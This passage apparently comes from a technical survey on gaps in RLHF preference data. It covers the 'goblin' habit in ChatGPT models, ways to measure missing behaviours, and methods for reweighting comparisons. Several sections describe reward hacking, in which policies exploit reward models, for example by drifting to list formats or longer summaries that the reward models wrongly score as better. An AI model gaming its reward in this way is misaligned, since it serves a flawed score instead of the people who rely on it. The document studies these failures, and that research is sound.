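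It is less clear whether missing comparisons caused Robometer's mistake. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the model on over a million recordings, including many failures, so its data didn't have the shortage of failures that Tian, Wu and Bajcsy describe. The training used three kinds of comparison: a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction, recordings of two different instructions, and a normal recording against one that was partly reversed. A model could get most of these right by recognising the type of task, without identifying which of two similar drawers the instruction meant. Liang and colleagues note that robot reward models often have to judge attempts unlike those in their training data.

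Luo and colleagues recommend adding comparisons in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Nobody has yet retrained Robometer with such examples, so the coverage explanation is plausible but untested. Luo and colleagues did confirm that the undeserved score came from the movement of other objects. When they edited the video to return those objects to their original places before Robometer scored it, training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

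### The goblin habit

A well-documented case from ChatGPT looks at first like a reward that spread beyond its data. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces this to training for "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

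OpenAI doesn't call this a coverage problem, and two faults could be involved. The reward could be wrong within the condition it was built for, by scoring Nerdy responses too highly for mentioning creatures. Or it could have been right for Nerdy responses but been wrongly extended to ordinary ones, for which nobody had judged whether people like goblins. Only the second fault is an error in extrapolating beyond the labelled condition.

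The evidence supports the first. When OpenAI compared responses to the same problem, the Nerdy reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. This doesn't quite prove that the words themselves earned the extra score, because responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. If playful responses usually had creatures in them, the two features would be hard to separate, like length and correctness in the earlier example, and there would be a gap in coverage inside the Nerdy condition. OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to check this, or said whether the reward was learned from comparisons.

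There is no evidence for the second fault, because OpenAI applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition. But creature words increased by almost the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt, so the policy had carried the habit beyond that condition. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which a model's rewarded outputs become training data for later models. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

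Experiments on smaller models confirm that a habit can spread without any reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that always included the word "goblin", with the same system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) in every example. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under the same prompt and 39% under others. With a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, the habit mostly stayed confined to the training prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher than under other prompts.

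Zhao and colleagues argue that a habit spreads further when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default. Earlier training also matters. When the researchers taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then taught it to flatter the user under other prompts, the flattery also spread more widely. These models learned from examples instead of rewards, so the results may not carry over exactly to ChatGPT. But they suggest that a playful prompt alone might not have spread the goblins so far, and that reusing the outputs as training data may have mattered a good deal.

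The loop could still create a coverage problem later. OpenAI notes that such outputs can also end up in preference data. If both responses in nearly every pair mention a goblin, labellers who are tired of goblins have no way to show it by choosing one response over the other.

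## Measuring which behaviours are missing

Nobody has a complete list of the behaviours that a language model can produce, so developers can't check such a list against the comparisons labellers have made and must measure the gaps indirectly. Some measures are used to find responses unlike those in the data, and others to find responses that the reward model may be scoring wrongly. These can be different responses, because a reward model may score an unfamiliar response correctly and a familiar one wrongly.

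### Probability ratios

The coverage coefficient uses the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the source of the data. To calculate this ratio, a developer runs both models on the response's text and, for each model, multiplies the probabilities it gives to the words. If several models supplied the responses, the source's probability is the average of theirs, weighted by how many responses each one supplied. The ratio can't be calculated if the responses were written by people or came from a commercial system that doesn't report probabilities.

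Developers more often track the KL divergence from the starting policy, because training already uses it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this is no substitute when the compared responses came from other models, as they generally do. A policy that hasn't moved has a divergence of zero, but its responses may still be very different from the ones that labellers compared.

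Ratios depend on wording as well as behaviour. If the policy gives each word of a 50-word answer a probability 10% higher than the source does, the ratio for the whole answer is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, though the answer may be ordinary. A developer can avoid this by comparing how often the policy and the source produce a kind of response, such as lists, but has to think of that kind first.

A sample can't establish the largest ratio either. If a developer draws 10,000 responses from the policy and none has a ratio above 50, the developer can be 95% confident that responses with ratios above 50 make up less than 0.03% of the policy's output. But those responses could have ratios of any size above 50. Even if a ratio is correct, a developer can't tell from it whether the reward model's score is wrong.

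### Distance from the data

A second approach compares responses by content. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The developer computes embeddings for the responses in the dataset and measures how far a new response's embedding is from them.

The choice of distance matters. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how features usually vary together. For a response with embedding $h$, it is

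$$D^2 = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding in the data and $\Sigma$ records the variance of each feature and how the features are correlated. Suppose that length and correctness each have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A long, correct response at (1, 1) and a long, wrong one at (1, −1) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. But $D^2$ is 2/1.9, or about 1.05, for the first and 2/0.1 = 20 for the second. If the features follow a normal distribution, a value as high as 20 should turn up only about once in 22,000 responses, so the measure would correctly pick out the long, wrong response as unusual.

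Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used this distance to detect policies that exploit their reward model. They trained reward models to compress each response into a short list of features that help predict the labels. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 judged to be exploiting the reward model consistently lay far from the starting policy's responses. The team summarised this by measuring the share of responses so distant that a normal distribution would produce them less than 1% of the time. This share should be about 1% if the responses have not shifted and the features are normally distributed, and a rise during training is a warning.

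Miao and colleagues measure distance from the starting policy's responses rather than from the preference data, so their method would not flag a behaviour that is common in those responses but missing from the data. The compression could also hide gaps. If a feature never differed between the two responses in a pair, it did not help predict the labels, and the reward model may have discarded it along with any sign that a response is unusual in that respect. A single average is also a poor summary of data that fall into separate clusters, because a response midway between two clusters can be close to the average but far from every example.

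Outsiders often can't calculate distances at all, because developers do not always release their training data. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, therefore tried a score that needs only the reward model's outputs for a pair of responses:

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}\right)$$

The method relies on a reward model giving higher outputs to texts that resemble its training data. In a test with English summaries and machine translations of them, the score distinguished translated pairs from English ones about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When only the prompts were in another language, it succeeded 63% of the time. One weakness is that adding 10 to both rewards lowers $S$ by 10 without changing the Bradley-Terry loss, so how well the score works depends partly on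 constants that the comparisons do not determine.

A response can also be close to the data and still get the wrong score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for small rewordings that keep the meaning of two responses but reverse the reward model's preference between them. The search uses the reward model's own gradients to choose which words to change, so it shows that such rewordings exist but not how common they are. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that distance from the data and disagreement between reward models can even give opposite indications.

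### Disagreement among reward models

When the comparisons don't determine a score, different training runs may fill the gap differently. A developer can therefore train several reward models on the same data and look for responses on which they disagree. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives the usual measure, which is the variance of the scores from $K$ reward models:

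$$U(x, y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(r_1(x, y), \dots, r_K(x, y)\big)$$

The unidentified constants are a problem here too. Two reward models could agree on every comparison, yet the variance would be large if one scored all the responses to a prompt 10 points higher. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero. Another option is to measure disagreement about the difference between two responses' scores.

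In one of the most thorough tests of the method, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given the same 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs scored different ones highest more than half the time. Disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of the models, as one would expect if the policy was moving into regions where the comparisons did not determine the reward.

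Models that shared a pretraining run disagreed less, and each overrated the responses that the others scored highest. This is a problem for the ensembles that need the least compute, because their members share the most. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes one with ten output layers on top of a single network. The ten layers still disagree on benchmark comparisons, but any mistake in the shared features is likely to affect all of them.

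Reward models can share errors even when they are pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, whether it trained against the average of five separately pretrained reward models or against most of them individually. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, so the labels did not obviously favour them. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. All the reward models scored these changes as improvements, so a developer watching for disagreement between them would not have noticed the errors.

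Reward models can agree in this way because they were trained similarly. In the length and correctness example, models with the same penalty on large weights would all give the long, wrong response the same score, even though no labeller had judged that response.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that analysing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share. Model $j$'s score is the true quality plus an error, $r_j = q + e_j$. For any function $h$, raising the quality to $q + h$ and lowering every error to $e_j - h$ leaves the scores unchanged. If three reward models all give a response 2 points, its true quality may be 2, or it may be −1 with every model overrating it by 3. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as a new human judgement.

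Afrin and Shihab also give a formula for how much a panel of $J$ models is worth. If their errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J - 1)\rho}$$

independent models would. In their audit, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned model. They show that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

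Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, but high disagreement is more useful. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) compares the disagreement between two reward models with quality as judged by a gold model. On ordinary responses the correlation was only −0.05, but very high disagreement indicated poor quality. The weak correlation doesn't show that disagreement is equally bad at finding scoring errors, because a good response can also have an uncertain score.

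### Accuracy on new kinds of comparison

A developer can also collect labelled comparisons of a kind missing from the training data and count how many the reward model gets right. Unlike the other measures, this one checks the model's scores against labellers' judgements. But it covers only the kinds of response that someone decided to test.

LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model trained on English summaries. It chose the better summary 72.3% of the time when the prompts and summaries were in English, 70.3% when the prompts were translated into French, Spanish or German, and 65.7% when the summaries were translated instead. Reward models may therefore be more sensitive to unfamiliar responses than to unfamiliar prompts, though this experiment used one model and one task.

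They then changed random words to create shifts of different sizes. For small changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than the reward model's confidence, so the model was most overconfident just outside its training data. For large changes, confidence fell too. Replacing the prompts with random words made surprisingly little difference, which suggests that the model's scores depended little on the text being summarised.

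Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They used three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets. They then tested it on new comparisons from the same dataset and on five other datasets. Accuracy was 3 to 14 percentage points lower on the other datasets. For example, the accuracy of a Gemma 7B reward model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 82.5% to 69.0%.

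Part of such a drop may occur because the other datasets are harder or have noisier labels. A fairer comparison holds the test set fixed and changes the training data. Lin and colleagues report the Gemma 2B figures needed for this comparison. Chatbot Arena, the third dataset, contains conversations in which users chose between two chatbots' answers.

| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
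|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

Comparing scores down each column, models trained on a different dataset score 12 to 16 points lower on HH-RLHF and 11 to 14 points lower on UltraFeedback than the model trained on the matching dataset. On Chatbot Arena, however, the model trained on UltraFeedback does as well as the one trained on Chatbot Arena. Reading across the row would suggest that the UltraFeedback model loses 3 points there, but that difference comes from the test set. UltraFeedback is also about 15 times as large as Chatbot Arena, which may make up for a poorer match.

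These losses still don't measure missing behaviours alone. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and people labelled the other two datasets, so a reward model can fail on a new dataset because that dataset's labellers preferred different responses.

Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to compare ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that direct preference optimisation produces. The implicit models did about 3 points worse on the unfamiliar datasets, and as much as 7 points worse in one case. The ordinary models did better in 52.4% of the tests on familiar data and 95.2% of those on unfamiliar data, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have seen little reason to prefer them. The difference also appeared in policies trained with the two kinds of reward model. Two further rounds of training raised a small model's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward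 model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### RMGAP

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark to test whether reward models can adapt to what different users want. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same basic request. The responses vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each of these attributes has five levels, and any two responses must be at least 8 levels apart in total. A language model read all four responses and wrote a prompt to suit each one. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition, and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per item.

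This design makes it easy to check whether a reward model uses the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time, so it would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time.

The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested were well above those levels but far from perfect:

| Reward model | Correct pairs | Best of four chosen | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
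|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank the responses | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |

The second model is nearly 30 times as large as the first but no more accurate, and its ranking usually changed when the prompt was reworded. The Skywork model did worst on reasoning, where it chose the best of four responses 42% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary chat. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical derivations and explanations of code leave less room for differences in style.

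The benchmark's safety prompts sound alarming but are harmless, and Zhou and Li removed responses that were standard refusals, so a high safety score provides no evidence that a reward model would prefer a refusal over a response that gives dangerous instructions. The prompts and responses are all in English, and language models wrote them. Zhou and Li also didn't examine what the 24 reward models had trained on. A low score could come from training data that seldom paired the same request with different styles, or from a model's poor understanding of the prompt.

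### The Mirage reward

A reward model can get an excellent test result because the test never covers the region where the reward is wrong. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) constructed an example of this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A simulated object has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward is identical to the true reward except near one spot, away from the route to the goal, where it is higher than at the goal.

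The comparison between Mirage and the true reward used a distance called EPIC. EPIC first removes differences that can't affect the best policy, then calculates the distance from how strongly the two rewards correlate over a set of recorded moves. A distance of 0 means that the rewards are equivalent on those moves, and the maximum is 1. The moves came from an object moving at random, from an expert, or from a mixture of the two.

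| Reward | Distance on random moves | Distance on expert moves | Distance on the mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on Mirage did far worse than one trained on the reward learned from preferences, even though Mirage looks closer to the true reward when measured on only random moves or only expert moves. Random moves rarely got the object around the wall to the false goal, and the expert had no reason to go there. Mixing the two kinds of moves exposed the problem because the expert moves got the object around the wall and the random ones then took it off the expert's route.

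Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much true reward a policy can lose by training on the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to $K$ times the distance, where no move is more than $K$ times as common under the trained policies as in the test data. $K$ is in effect a coverage coefficient for the test set. On expert moves, the distance for Mirage is tiny, but a policy that heads for the false goal makes moves the expert almost never made. $K$ is therefore huge, and the small distance does not guarantee a small loss.

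The same reasoning applies to a preference test set. If it omits responses that a policy might learn to give, a reward model can have high accuracy on the test set and still have a large error on those responses.

### Estimating how many types remain unseen

Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species live in a forest, including those they haven't yet found. These methods could also estimate how much is missing from a preference dataset, which the other measures don't do. The two examples below use invented numbers.

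Suppose that someone sorts 1,000 comparisons into behaviour types, one type per comparison, and that 60 of the comparisons show a type that appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next comparison shows a new type is

$$\hat{p}_{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{60}{1000} = 6\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of comparisons. To see why, take one comparison out of the dataset at random and ask whether its type appears among the other 999. It doesn't if the comparison was one of the 60, so the chance is 6%. The comparison taken out stands in for the next one to arrive.

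The estimate assumes that the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed source. Chance would move it by a percentage point or two. It measures the share of future draws that would belong to missing types, not the number of those types, so the 6% could consist of 60 types that each make up 0.1% of draws or 6,000 that each make up 0.001%.

Good-Turing also can't detect anything outside the sampling frame. If the developer removed every prompt about weapons, the next 1,000 comparisons from the same procedure won't include one either, so the estimate could be close to zero even though the whole subject is missing.

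Policy training also changes the source. If no response becomes more than $C$ times as likely, the unseen types can grow to at most $C$ times their original share. With $C = 5$, the 6% could become 30%. With $C = 20$, as in the earlier example, the limit is 120%, which doesn't constrain a share that can't exceed 100% anyway.

Capture-recapture uses two searches. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Statisticians use the same method to estimate how many people a census has missed. For behaviours, one search might be a team of people trying out prompts and the other an automated hunt for responses that the reward model overrates. If the first finds 200 types, the second finds 150 and 60 are in both, the estimated total is

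$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{60} = 500$$

The second search found 60 of the 200 types already known, or 30%. If the 150 types it found are also 30% of all types, there are 500 in total. Together the searches found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 types, which leaves an estimated 210 that neither found.

This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, that the set of types doesn't change between them, and that a type found by one search is no easier for the other to find. The last assumption is the least plausible, because some behaviours are more obvious than others. Suppose there are 100 obvious types, each with a 70% chance of turning up in either search, and 945 obscure ones, each with a 14% chance in the first search and an 8% chance in the second. The searches would again find about 200 and 150 types, with about 60 in common, so the estimate would still be 500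 even though the true number is 1,045.

Searches that look in different places cause the opposite error. If one team works mostly in English and the other mostly in French, they will find few types in common and the estimate will be too high. A second search with a different frame does have an advantage over Good-Turing, because it can find behaviours that the original procedure could never have produced, though it will still miss any type that neither search could reach.

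### What counts as a behaviour type

There is no standard for deciding whether two behaviours are of the same type, whereas biologists can usually agree on whether two beetles belong to the same species. For example, it is unclear whether an apologetic refusal is a different type from a blunt one, or whether an apologetic refusal in Portuguese is a different type again.

The Good-Turing estimate for the same dataset can depend on what counts as a type. If every distinct text counts as its own type, nearly all of the 1,000 comparisons will show a type seen only once, and the estimated chance of a new type will be near 100%. If the only types are "the assistant helps" and "the assistant refuses", both will appear many times and the estimate will be zero.

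For a reward model, a sensible rule is to put responses in different types when people might reasonably judge them differently. This requires some idea of which features matter, and a missing feature may be one that nobody has thought of. The types also need to record combinations of features. A scheme that lists "long" and "wrong" separately would count both as covered by a dataset of long, correct answers and short, wrong ones, even though the dataset has no answers that are both long and wrong.

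Sorting errors affect both estimates. If a labeller files a familiar behaviour under a new name, the behaviour looks like a type seen only once and raises the Good-Turing figure. In the capture-recapture example, failing to recognise ten of the 60 shared types would raise the estimated total from 500 to 600. A developer could define the types before looking at the counts, have two people sort the same sample, and repeat the estimate with broader and narrower types. If the estimate changes from 2% to 40%, neither figure is much use as a measure of coverage.

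## Reweighting the comparisons already collected

A developer who finds too few examples of some behaviour in a dataset can give the existing ones more weight. This avoids the cost of new labels, and survey organisations do it routinely. If young people make up 20% of a country's adults but only 10% of a survey's respondents, the pollster counts each young respondent twice and each older one about 0.89 times.

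### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

In the earlier example of nonresponse, 720 of 900 common pairs (80%) and 30 of 100 rare ones (30%) had usable labels. Reweighting gives each labeled pair a weight of one divided by its chance of getting a label, so a common pair counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and a rare one counts 1/0.3, or about 3.33, times. The weighted totals are 900 and 100, as in the original mix.

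The same idea works for a training loss. Suppose the developer drew $N$ pairs. Let $R_i$ be 1 if pair $i$ has a usable label and 0 if not, $p_i$ the chance that it has one, and $\ell_i$ the loss on that pair. The weighted estimate of the average loss is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i\,\ell_i}{p_i}$$

Since $R_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$, each term averages $p_i \times \ell_i / p_i = \ell_i$, so the estimate equals, on average, the loss that the developer would have calculated with every label present. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, and they call $p_i$ the propensity. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied it to training recommender systems, which have a similar problem because users rate only some items.

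The method assumes that every pair has some chance of getting a label, that labels are missing at random, and that the developer knows the propensities. In practice the developer has to estimate them. If 30 of 100 rare pairs were labeled and the developer estimated their propensity at 60% instead of 30%, the weights would make those 30 pairs count as only 50 instead of 100.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, describe a partial safeguard called the doubly robust estimator. It uses a prediction $\hat{\ell}_i$ of the loss on every pair, labelled or not, and corrects the prediction wherever a label exists:

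$$\hat{L}_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{\ell}_i + \frac{R_i(\ell_i - \hat{\ell}_i)}{p_i}\right)$$

If the predictions are right, the correction is zero and the propensities don't matter. If the propensities are right, the correction cancels the prediction errors on average. The estimate can still be wrong if both are wrong.

### Matching labellers to a population

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested the proposal by Eckman, Plank and Kreuter to weight labels so that they match a population. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. The developer sorts labellers into groups, for example by age, and gives the labels from group $s$ the weight

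$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ is its share of the labellers. PAIR then multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each label until it appears that many times.

Suppose each item has six labels from group A and three from group B, and each group makes up half of the population. The weights are 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75 for A and 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR copies each of B's labels once, and the item ends up with six labels from each group.

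Reweighting a preference dataset could noticeably change a reward. If 40% of group A and 80% of group B prefer one response to another, the overall share preferring it is 53% before weighting and 60% after. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between the two responses then rises from about 0.13 to about 0.41.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on a different task, labelling 3,000 tweets as offensive or not. They started from real labels and simulated two kinds of labeller, one less likely than average to find a tweet offensive and one more likely. The two differed from the average by 5 to 30 percentage points. The researchers then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on a balanced set of labels, two unbalanced sets and a set that PAIR had corrected.

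They compared the model's predicted probabilities with the actual share of labellers who found each tweet offensive. The model did about as well with the corrected labels as with the balanced ones. It did worse with the unbalanced labels, and the error grew as the two kinds of labeller differed more. The F1 score, which only measures whether the yes-or-no answers are right, was nearly the same for all four. Better probabilities would be valuable in a reward model, since policy training responds to the size of a reward gap as well as its direction.

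For hate speech, a rarer label, PAIR made no clear improvement overall, though it did help on tweets that divided the labellers fairly evenly. The simulation was also favourable to PAIR because labellers' group membership was the only source of systematic disagreement. A real developer has to work out which traits affect people's judgements and find reliable population figures for those traits.

### Correcting for which responses users rate

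User feedback poses a harder problem because users choose what to rate. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train reward models on users' clicks, copies and upvotes. They point out that users tend to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about, and that some feedback doesn't match what the user thought. CausalRM uses propensities to reweight the responses that users rated, and a modified loss to allow for mistaken ratings. After policy training, it improved results on two safety benchmarks, by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench.

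The earlier work on recommender systems by Li and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, shows how the two corrections can fit together. Let $\rho_{01}$ be the chance that a user who likes an item leaves a negative rating, and $\rho_{10}$ the chance that a user who dislikes it leaves a positive one. Write $\ell(1)$ for the loss on a positive rating and $\ell(0)$ for the loss on a negative one. When the recorded rating is positive, the corrected loss is

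$$\tilde{\ell}(1) = \frac{(1 - \rho_{10})\,\ell(1) - \rho_{01}\,\ell(0)}{1 - \rho_{01} - \rho_{10}}$$

For a negative rating, the formula is the same with the two outcomes swapped. The weighted loss is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i}{p_i}\,\tilde{\ell}(r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the recorded rating. To see how the correction works, suppose that 60% of users like an item, that 10% of them rate it negatively by mistake, and that 20% of the others rate it positively by mistake. The recorded share of positive ratings is 0.9 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 62%. Knowing the error rates, one can recover the true share as (0.62 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 60%.

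Li and colleagues assume that the error rates are the same for every item. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, argue that this is unrealistic for reward models. Few people will misjudge an answer that ignores a plain instruction, but many may disagree about whether a practical answer is better than a sympathetic one. They add that the noisy feedback alone is generally not enough to work out error rates that vary, so they also use a small set of trusted labels.

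Propensity weighting can also fail when users who dislike a response are more likely to rate it. CausalRM defines the propensity as the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response. In the earlier example, 7 of the 700 people who liked a response and 9 of the 300 who disliked it left a rating. Weighting each positive rating by 100 and each negative rating by 33.3 would correctly give 700 and 300, but the developer would need to know how much more often unhappy users respond. The average propensity for this response is 16 in 1,000, which gives every rating the same weight, 62.5, and leaves the ratings 56% negative.

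Weighting by response therefore restores the balance between responses that attract many ratings and those that attract few. It doesn't correct for which users rate a particular response, unless the developer also knows the user traits that explain why some users rate it and others don't.

Weighting can even make a reward model worse. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback that consists only of positive actions, such as copying a response. A user who doesn't copy a response may dislike it, or may like it but have no reason to copy it. The researchers simulated such feedback from three labelled datasets and measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained. Both the basic method and the version with inverse probability weights treated the absence of a positive action as dislike.

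| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | With inverse probability weights | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 11.8% | 5.5% | 31.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 14.6% | 14.8% | 52.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.4% | 59.1% | 78.7% |

ImplicitRM, the team's proposed method, estimates the probability that each silent user was satisfied. Its advantage suggests that a developer has to understand why feedback is missing before choosing weights. But the team also simulated the users' decisions to respond, so the results don't show how well any of these methods would work with real users.

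### Weighting towards the current policy

Even if a dataset matched the starting policy's responses perfectly, it would stop matching them once the policy changed. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to fix this by reweighting the original comparisons to resemble comparisons between the current policy's responses. They call the method OCRM. Each pair gets an importance weight, which is the pair's probability under the current policy $\pi_i$ divided by its probability under the starting policy $\pi_1$:

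$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

If both responses have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times. The chance that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ doesn't appear in the formula, because it is the same whichever policy wrote the responses and so cancels. The reward model then minimises the weighted loss

$$L_w(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \log \sigma\big(r(x_j, y_{w,j}) - r(x_j, y_{l,j})\big)$$

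Ackermann and colleagues show that reweighting is still necessary with a very large dataset if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's true preferences. The best fit then depends on the mix of comparisons, as it did for the preferences that no set of scores could reproduce.

Suppose answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words have true rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each extra 100 words. Of the starting policy's pairs, 99% compare 100 words with 200 and 1% compare 300 with 400. With unlimited labels, the best-fitting amount is +0.98. Training then pushes the policy towards longer answers, until it is choosing between 300 and 400 words. The reward model predicts that people will prefer the 400-word answer 73% of the time, but the true figure is 27%. Collecting more comparisons in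 the old proportions would not change the +0.98. If the developer reweights the data so that the longer pairs make up 99% of the total weight, the best-fitting amount becomes −0.98, close to the true difference of −1 for the current policy's pairs.

In general, let $L_i$ be the expected loss on the current policy's pairs. If $\theta^\circ$ is the best parameter setting for the starting policy's pairs and $\theta^*$ is the best for the current policy's, then

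$$L_i(\theta^\circ) \ge L_i(\theta^*)$$

With more of the old data, the ordinary estimate gets closer to $\theta^\circ$, while the weighted estimate gets closer to $\theta^*$. This correction matters less when the reward model is flexible enough to fit people's preferences closely everywhere.

The corrected reward model is more accurate only near the current policy. In the example, it now wrongly prefers 100 words to 200. Ackermann and colleagues therefore also change the KL penalty so that it keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to the starting policy.

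### The staged algorithm and its results

Ideally, the developer would retrain the reward model after every change to the policy, but this would take far too much computation. OCRM does it in stages:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the starting policy, collect labels and train a reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against this reward model with PPO, until it has generated 100,000 responses.
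3. Calculate how likely each response in the original dataset is under the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with the resulting weights.
4. Continue training the policy against the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the start of this stage. Repeat steps 3 and 4 as needed.

At the start of each new stage, the algorithm also resets the optimiser and the part of PPO that predicts future rewards.

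Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM mainly on summaries of Reddit posts. As in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a strong reward model stood in for people. It labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged how often the trained policy's summary beat a reference summary. For Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds:

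| Method | Average win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8% | 4.5 |
| DPO | 43.7% | 0.7 |
| PPO | 62.9% | 2.7 |
| OCRM, two rounds | 71.4% | 2.9 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 73.6% | 1.7 |

PPO and the three-round version of OCRM each trained on 300,000 generated responses, so the improvement didn't come from longer policy training. Retraining the reward model raised the total running time from 549 minutes to 653.

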